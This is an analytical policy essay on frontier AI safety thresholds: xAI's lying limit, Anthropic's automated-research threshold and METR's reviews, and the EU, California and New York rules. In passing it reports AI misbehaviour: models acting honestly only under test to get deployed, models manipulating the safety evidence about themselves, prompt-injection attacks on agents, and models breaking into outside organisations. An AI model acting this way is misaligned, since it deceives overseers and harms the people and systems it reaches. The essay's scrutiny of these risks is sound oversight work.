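xAI explained that Grok Code Fast 1 had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The first point is reasonable, since a less capable model can do less damage. The second is weaker, because a coding agent acts on real computer systems, where loss of control could matter more than in conversation. In any case, the criterion made no exception for weak models or coding tools. The framework did contain a general clause that allowed expected benefits to outweigh a bad result on a particular test, but xAI's explanation rested on low risk, not on benefits.

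It is harder to tell whether the limit on restricted questions had any effect. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of a broader set of criminal requests, even under jailbreak attacks, but xAI did not report a separate result for the test it had developed with SecureBio. About a week after xAI published these figures, the blogger found that Grok 4 would still give detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, though it soon stopped. That answer is a reason to doubt that xAI's questions resembled those of real users, but one such answer does not prove that the model exceeded the limit of 1 in 20.

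The limits may have encouraged xAI to add filters and honesty instructions. No published evidence shows that the limits delayed or prevented a release, and the one clear breach had no visible consequence.

### What a numerical limit is worth

The breach was obvious because the limit was a number. Anyone could compare the score of 71.9% with the limit of 50%, whereas an outsider who thinks OpenAI has not "sufficiently" minimised a risk can only disagree with its judgement. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer uses a public test and reports the score. xAI did both for MASK but neither for the restricted-question test.

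The more serious problem is that the score may not measure the danger. MASK tests whether a model will say false things when its instructions encourage it to. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the result has little to do with whether a model would pursue goals of its own. Such a model might behave honestly in tests to get deployed. It might also recognise the zoo question as a test, a problem that xAI acknowledged in its framework.

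An average can also hide a dangerous gap. Suppose the restricted questions covered 25 topics equally, and a model refused all of them except those on one topic. It would answer 4% of the questions and pass, even if that topic was how to make a nerve agent. A fixed set of questions is poor evidence about jailbreaks too, because an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works reliably can use it every time.

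A model can also improve on the measure that has a limit while getting worse on others. Grok 4.20 lied less than Grok 4, but it carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, compared with 14% for Grok 4. In another test, attackers hid instructions in the material an agent was reading. They succeeded 33% of the time against Grok 4.20, compared with 2% against Grok 4. xAI had set no limit for either test. The two models may have had different instructions during testing, so the comparisons are only rough.

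A developer can also choose a limit that its model already meets. The evidence that xAI did this with the 50% figure is mixed. The figure first appeared as an example in the February draft, when Grok 2's score would have failed it, so xAI did not simply copy Grok 4's result. But that August, xAI kept this figure, which Grok 4 met, and dropped the ceilings that Grok 4 exceeded.

### Back to judgement

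xAI (2025) kept both criteria when it updated the framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with California law, but the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 includes neither (xAI, 2026). xAI now determines whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a safety margin, using terms from the EU's Code of Practice. The decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI refers to risk tiers for each kind of danger but does not publish them.

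The new rule is broader than the old one: it covers development as well as release, and a model can no longer pass just by doing well on two tests. xAI also didn't need to remove the honesty limit to release its latest models, since Grok 4.20 had scored well below 50% in April. But outsiders can no longer identify a breach as they did with Grok Code Fast 1.

In August 2026, xAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, although the published framework contains no such figures. The model scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the average xAI had once cited for expert virologists. It lied in 1.9% of cases on the honesty test, but xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The change is sensible for questions like the one about the zoo, but it means the score cannot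 be compared with Grok 4's 43% or with the old limit.

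## The threshold for AI that automates AI research

The threshold for automated AI research concerns models that do enough of the work of AI research to speed up the development of their successors. A company can cross it without releasing anything, whereas most of the rules described so far take effect when a company offers a model to customers or publishes its weights. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon had all recognised this danger in their policies by April 2025, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). Anthropic introduced its threshold in October 2024 and has revised it four times since. In November 2026, the company determined that it had met the threshold.

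### Why limit a model that no customer can use

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. If this trend continues far enough, an AI system could design and develop its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that it could make keeping control of AI harder for people.

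One reason for a limit is that AI progress could outpace safety work. Suppose a company's models improve ninefold a year on some measure, and its safety team needs four months to prepare new safeguards. The models improve about 2.1-fold while the team works. If the pace doubles, they improve about 4.3-fold in the same four months, so the safeguards may be out of date by the time they are ready.

A model that does much of a company's research may also produce much of the evidence the company uses to judge the model's safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that such models might be able to manipulate that evidence, and says that anyone assessing them should consider this possibility thoroughly.

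People can misuse an unreleased model too. A state that stole the weights could use them to accelerate its own programme, and a company's staff often have tools with fewer restrictions than its products. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers at this threshold prevent even their most privileged insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from bypassing the rules on internal use.

A rule that covers only public release would not address any of this. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered Model 2, which the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Under version 2 of its policy, an earlier version, Anthropic could store or deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place, so the policy also applied to unreleased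 models. The current policy requires risk reports to cover, at a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

### Two levels, then one

In the 2024 version, a model crossed the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. A company could hand its junior work to a model long before progress sped up dramatically, and in March 2025 Anthropic split the two conditions into separate levels.

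If a model reached the lower level, where it could automate entry-level AI research work, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. If a model reached the upper level, where it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic also needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop states from stealing the weights.

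In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. But it said that confidently ruling out that level was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. In effect, it did much of what the lower level required without finding that the model had reached it.

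Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the two levels with a single, much higher threshold, so entry-level automation no longer triggered anything by itself. Anthropic kept much of the lower level's safeguard by requiring regular risk reports that cover misalignment, although the change looks like loosening because it came just as Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below that level. In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add an earlier or more easily measured threshold with less demanding requirements.

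The first evidence that models fell below the new threshold was weak. Anthropic's first risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, relying partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse and its framing was poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

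### What it means to double the rate of progress

Under the current policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic has defined dramatic acceleration differently in each version of the policy.

| Version | Acceleration that meets the threshold |
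|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in a single year |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Double the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, if continuing the trend "could" bring further acceleration |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Also double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three model generations, if further acceleration seems "likely" |

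Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also require that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the company would normally make in two. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by nine, so two such years would multiply it by 81. A company that doubled its rate of progress would achieve that 81-fold increase in one year.

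Doubling the pace of progress in models' overall capabilities is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, and the company may not have enough chips to run twice as many. Readers had noticed that the wording of version 3.0 could mean either kind of doubling, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies that it means progress in overall capabilities.

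This difference is why an eightfold increase in code is weak evidence of whether the threshold has been reached. If tasks other than coding took half of everyone's time and nobody could speed them up or skip them, faster coding could at most double total output, according to an example in online discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa. Some at METR dispute Kwa's own conclusions about researchers' productivity.

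The July revision made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI kept it at the ninefold rate of earlier years. Under version 3.1 this would count as a doubling, because a ninefold increase would have taken two years without AI. Under version 3.4 it would not count, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that if AI is only making up for a slowdown, the trend may well continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

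That is a reasonable account of the threat, but a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research. If whatever was slowing progress went away, progress could accelerate quickly. The revision also took effect on 8 July, and the August risk report assessed Anthropic's models as of only a week later. Anthropic said the change followed internal discussion of how to apply the threshold, which had "proven difficult to operationalize", but it cited no new evidence about the danger.

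### Just below two

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic estimated from leading indicators (early signs of faster research) that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". But rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic was less sure of this than before, partly because its models had become too good for its best task-based tests to be informative.

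The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and published its findings on 5 November. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought the public report had understated the speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

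In Anthropic's ninefold example, an acceleration of 1.97 would produce a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling. No existing measure is precise enough to distinguish the two. A company with an estimate this close to the threshold has to decide how to treat the uncertainty, and in August Anthropic treated the threshold as uncrossed. With Opus 4, however, it had applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold.

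METR also published a wider study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and they took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks and compared the period since October 2025 with the previous year and a half.

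| METR's estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Acceleration since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Acceleration across all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim concerned performance on well-specified tasks, which may improve faster than the ability to choose good research questions. The lower figure for the whole industry could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

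METR's central figures imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been otherwise, which is less than the doubling that the policy describes. Progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI. This calculation understates AI's effect if AI was already contributing during the earlier period, which it may have been. Near the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives slightly more than two.

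Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present this as its view, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agreed that progress had clearly accelerated and said that this was easy to miss by looking only at released models. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is further evidence that a rule based on public releases would take effect late.

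### The November determination

Anthropic disclosed its change of mind in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, so its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, had to describe the risks to its business. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that the passage on AI research changed twice in the next fifteen days.

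| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though no current model exceeded it |
| 9 November (Claude Mythos 5.2 system card) | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
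| 10 November | It had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" |

The system card and the filing of 10 November are compatible. In the card, Anthropic assessed only Mythos 5.2, and thought the model was not close to replacing the company's research staff. The filing concerned the pace of progress across models, and the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

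Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for benchmark results. Those results show how fast a company was progressing when it built the models it is testing, so they lag behind its current pace. If Anthropic waited for them, it might recognise a dangerous acceleration only after its staff had spent months working with the models causing it. Acting on a forecast also partly answers the criticism that Anthropic had been too slow to concede the point in August.

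Forecasts are also harder for outsiders to check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts of how future models would perform. METR had not asked to use the unreleased models itself. Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

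According to METR, Anthropic made the redactions to keep confidential details from helping its competitors speed up. This concern is serious because publishing methods for faster AI research would worsen the danger that the threshold addresses. Brinsa objects that the public received the verdict without the evidence, and that oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. These points make a strong case for outside reviewers with full access. METR's work at Anthropic came close to this, although Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

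IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that sceptics have also suggested a warning about self-improving AI is good publicity for a company selling shares. A week after the determination, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an estimated price of $70 to $78 each for 825 million shares, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total. But publicity is not the best explanation, because a company can be held liable for misleading investors and METR had independently found a similar acceleration days earlier.

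### What the determination obliged Anthropic to do

The determination did not require Anthropic to pause. In the policy, its plan for a company at this threshold is to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff and models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings;
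- make its own red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme;
- report on all of this, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, before the determination. The policy sets no deadline for the rest of the work. Anthropic also recommends much stricter industry-wide measures for this threshold, including protection against theft by top-tier states, but does not commit to them.

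It is unclear whether Anthropic's determination requires outside review of heavily redacted reports. The requirement applies only if a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based the determination on its pace and its future models and said its newest released model had not met the threshold, so it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. Mowshowitz had already urged the Long-Term Benefit Trust to use its power to request a review, which the Trust had not done for the August report.

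Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead. The promise covers a model past the threshold that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but a clear lead would be hard to establish while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar ability.

Under the 2025 policy, a model at the upper level would have needed ASL-4 security before Anthropic could deploy or even store it. Karnofsky thought that achieving such security in time would have required something close to a pause. The earlier rule used a different baseline, the average pace from 2018 to 2024, so the same evidence might not have met its threshold. Still, this is the clearest case so far in which the February rewrite may have spared Anthropic a pause.

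Anthropic wrote in its 10 November filing that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

Anthropic may also change the rule again. On 2 November it told investors that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models fully autonomously without effective human oversight, even if this became technically possible. According to IT之家, it was considering revising the policy to keep people in control of frontier development. The current threshold mostly requires research and reporting, while a firm rule of this kind would restrict how Anthropic uses a model internally, whether or not it releases the model.

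### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have two levels for automated research.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | People have used the model to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
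| Upper level | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Response | Stronger security at the lower level; at the upper level, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and an approved safety case before high-risk internal use |
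| Latest status described here | GPT-6 Astra was below the lower level in September 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level in November 2025 |

OpenAI's upper level requires a fivefold acceleration, so the doubling that Anthropic expects would not reach it. But OpenAI sets a condition for halting at that level, whereas Anthropic's lower threshold leads mainly to research and reports. A company could therefore double its rate of progress under either policy without having to stop.

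The lower levels are harder to reconcile. If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it has probably helped each researcher at least as much as one good assistant would. OpenAI judged that Astra, a model of similar ability, falls short of this, which is surprising, though OpenAI may use its models differently or gain less from faster coding.

Google's lower level depends on what a model has already done, so Google cannot reach it through a forecast as Anthropic did. In 2024 Google gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. It had dropped that figure by version 3.0, so its own staff decide how much acceleration is "substantial". However, Google's requirement for internal use is stricter than Anthropic's, because approval must come before use. Anthropic can start using a model and publish its analysis up to 30 days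 after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

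## The EU Code of Practice and American state laws

When developers wrote their first frameworks, no law specifically required them to have one. That changed on 2 August 2025, when the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) followed on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws make parts of the voluntary frameworks legally binding, but none sets the level of danger at which a developer has to stop.

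### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". This is the risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that arises specifically from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the best existing models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception.

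A fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or find a measure more closely tied to capability.

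The Act requires the developer of a covered model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. As CSET points out, it is unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice, and the Act does not specify how much risk may remain. The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 to supply the detail. A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive evidence. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show another way that it meets them.

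### How Commitment 4 works

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the release rule in Commitment 4 of its safety and security chapter.

The developer first describes in its framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to cover four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer then has to justify why using these tiers will keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It also outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

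The developer then compares the test results with its criteria, allowing a safety margin. The margin has to account for improvements after the assessment, tests that understate the model's ability, and safeguards that attackers might get around. Suppose a tier in the earlier cyberattack example begins at a 3% success rate and the model scores 2.6% in tests. If similar tests had measured only four-fifths of the true rate in the past, the true figure would be 3.25%, and a prudent developer would treat the tier as reached. The Code sets no minimum margin, so another developer could choose a smaller one.

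The developer may proceed with developing, using or releasing a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it has to restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The condition therefore also applies to a model that the developer's own staff are using before launch.

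Finally, the developer explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include a detailed justification, the safety margin, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer can redact only what national security law requires. It does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, and the report is not due until the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete it.

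Commitment 4 contains no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all kept such exceptions in their own policies, and it is unclear whether the AI Office would accept a criterion based on marginal risk. The Code does use marginal reasoning for security, where a developer need not protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

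### Easier treatment for similar models

A developer can skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each danger, the developer must not foresee any materially different route to harm or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially add to the risk.

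If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to obtain independent outside evaluations for that danger or give outside evaluators free access after launch. The developer still has to send the AI Office a report and justify the comparison. The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already been fully assessed.

The weakness is that a reference model may never have been assessed under the Code. It must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in March 2025 without a safety report, could therefore qualify. This matters more for cheaper models and companies that trail the frontier than for the leading developers' new flagships, which are much more capable than the models of mid-2025.

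### What changed after the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), circulated in March, differed from the final text in several provisions on acceptable risk.

| Provision | Third draft | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, tendencies, harmful outcomes, expected harm or other listed measures | Capabilities, with other measures as optional additions | More uniform |
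| Tier that every developer must include | One at which the risk is unacceptable, particularly without safeguards | One that the model has not reached | Looser |
| Outside standard for the criteria | Best practice endorsed by recognised international bodies, or AI Office guidance where available | None in Commitment 4 | Looser |
| Safety margin | "Sufficiently wide", and expressed as a number where possible | "Appropriate" | Looser |
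| Role of the criteria | They inform the decision to proceed | The developer proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable | Tighter |
| Easier treatment | Models derived directly from one assessed under the Code | Models comparable to a reference model, which may predate the Code | Looser |

The final text is stricter than the draft about what must follow when a developer finds a risk unacceptable, but it gives developers more freedom to decide whether a risk is unacceptable. The draft would have required each developer to name a level of danger that it considered unacceptable. Its example was a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, at no more than the cost of human experts. Under the final text, a developer can list that ability as a tier, have a model that reaches it, and still judge the risk acceptable if it can justify that judgment.

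The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had warned in a note that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole" and had asked for critical feedback, but the drafters then broadened the definition.

An earlier change did more to prevent a common standard. The second draft had required tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", which would have let outsiders compare companies' limits. The drafters removed this requirement from the third draft because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers differently. In the same draft, they made tiers optional for dangers outside the main list, crediting "stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone. The final text has no notes explaining changes, so readers cannot tell from it who wanted the later ones.

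One public set of requests is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register. It argued that outside assessment should be optional and that manipulation should come off the list of mandatory dangers. The drafters kept manipulation on the list and kept outside assessment mandatory, with exceptions. They dropped another requirement the submission opposed, a separate assessment for each model four weeks after the developer notified the Commission. The submission made no specific request about risk tiers, so it does not explain why the "unacceptable" tier disappeared.

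### Whether fixed tiers stop developers from moving the line

Setting a limit in advance is meant to bind a company later, but the Code allows developers to set theirs quite late. A developer must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. By then, the developer may already have early test results.

The developer can also change the framework afterwards. The Code of Practice requires it to explain how and why in a changelog and to give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The developer doesn't need permission and can rely on the new tiers immediately.

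Sometimes the Code even requires a new tier. Suppose a developer has set tiers at success rates of 2% and 4%, and its next model reaches 5%. The Code requires at least one tier above the model's level, so the developer has to add another, perhaps at 8%. It must still justify why the risk at 5% is acceptable, but the 4% tier it set earlier is not a binding limit.

The companies' revisions suggest that this would have prevented little. When Anthropic narrowed its automated-research threshold in July 2026, it published a new version number and its reasons, which is most of what the Code requires for an update. Under the Code, xAI could also have removed its limit on lying, as long as it explained the change.

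Fixed tiers therefore don't stop developers from moving the line, but the rules make it harder to do so unnoticed. The AI Office can compare the old and new versions of a developer's framework and ask what evidence supports the change. It also has the developer's forecast of when its models would exceed the highest tier reached so far, so a convenient revision shortly before that date should stand out. The public can see much less, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. For example, xAI's current framework refers to risk tiers that the AI Office should be able to read but outsiders cannot.

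### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic, Amazon and IBM signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Commitment 4, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to any models Meta offers in the EU.

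Mistral signed the Code, but by July 2026 it had still not published the framework it promised at Seoul. This does not necessarily breach the Code. A developer can give its framework to the AI Office and may not have to publish even a summary, so outsiders might never see a framework written to meet a legal duty.

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. These powers let the Commission overrule a developer that has judged its own model acceptable, which the Code gives it no way to do.

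The EU did delay other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. The date for the model rules did not change. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

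When enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's drafters had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and asked for faster hiring and higher pay to attract technical experts.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). They went to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web.

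The summer's security incidents gave the AI Office its first difficult case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned both companies about models that had broken into outside organisations, after it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how the models are used. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

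Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Code also covers development, but it describes a way to comply with the Act and cannot extend the Act's scope. If the Commission loses this argument, the EU rules will be weakest where the incidents occurred, inside companies that were testing models with safeguards turned off.

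The questioning was still under way in late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model by early December. Its requests may lead to a fine or a restriction, but nobody has yet tested whether it would reject a company's own finding that a risk is acceptable.

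### California's SB 53

SB 53 uses a higher computing threshold than the EU. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

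- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up through many small attacks. In the earlier example, each successful attack causes $2 million in damage. A thousand of them would cause $2 billion, but would not count unless they formed one incident.

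A large developer has to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds and applies safeguards, and how it reviews them before deploying a model or using one extensively internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. It also has to publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

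SB 53 makes releasing a dangerous model unlawful only if the company's own framework rules the release out. If xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 after January 2026, it could have faced a penalty for breaching its own limit on lying. A company that had promised only to use its overall judgement would have been much harder to penalise for the same release.

The law may therefore discourage companies from making precise promises. xAI dropped its numerical limits six months after updating its framework for California. The timing is consistent with the law having had this effect but doesn't prove it, because xAI was also adopting the EU's terms and could have released its latest models without dropping the limit on lying.

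An early dispute showed how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had earlier checked the Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High for cyberattacks, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that were missing. OpenAI denied the violation, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A court would have to settle the dispute by interpreting wording that OpenAI wrote and could revise.

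### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to prohibiting dangerous releases. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Because the law would have set this standard rather than the developer, a court could have found a release unreasonable even if the company had followed its own framework.

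Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, and removed the ban on deployment. New York kept some stricter rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill.

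| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| When a release breaks the rules | If the developer has not found the risks acceptable (for signatories of the Code) | If the developer's framework rules it out | If the developer's framework rules it out |
| Can a regulator block or withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |
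| In force | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

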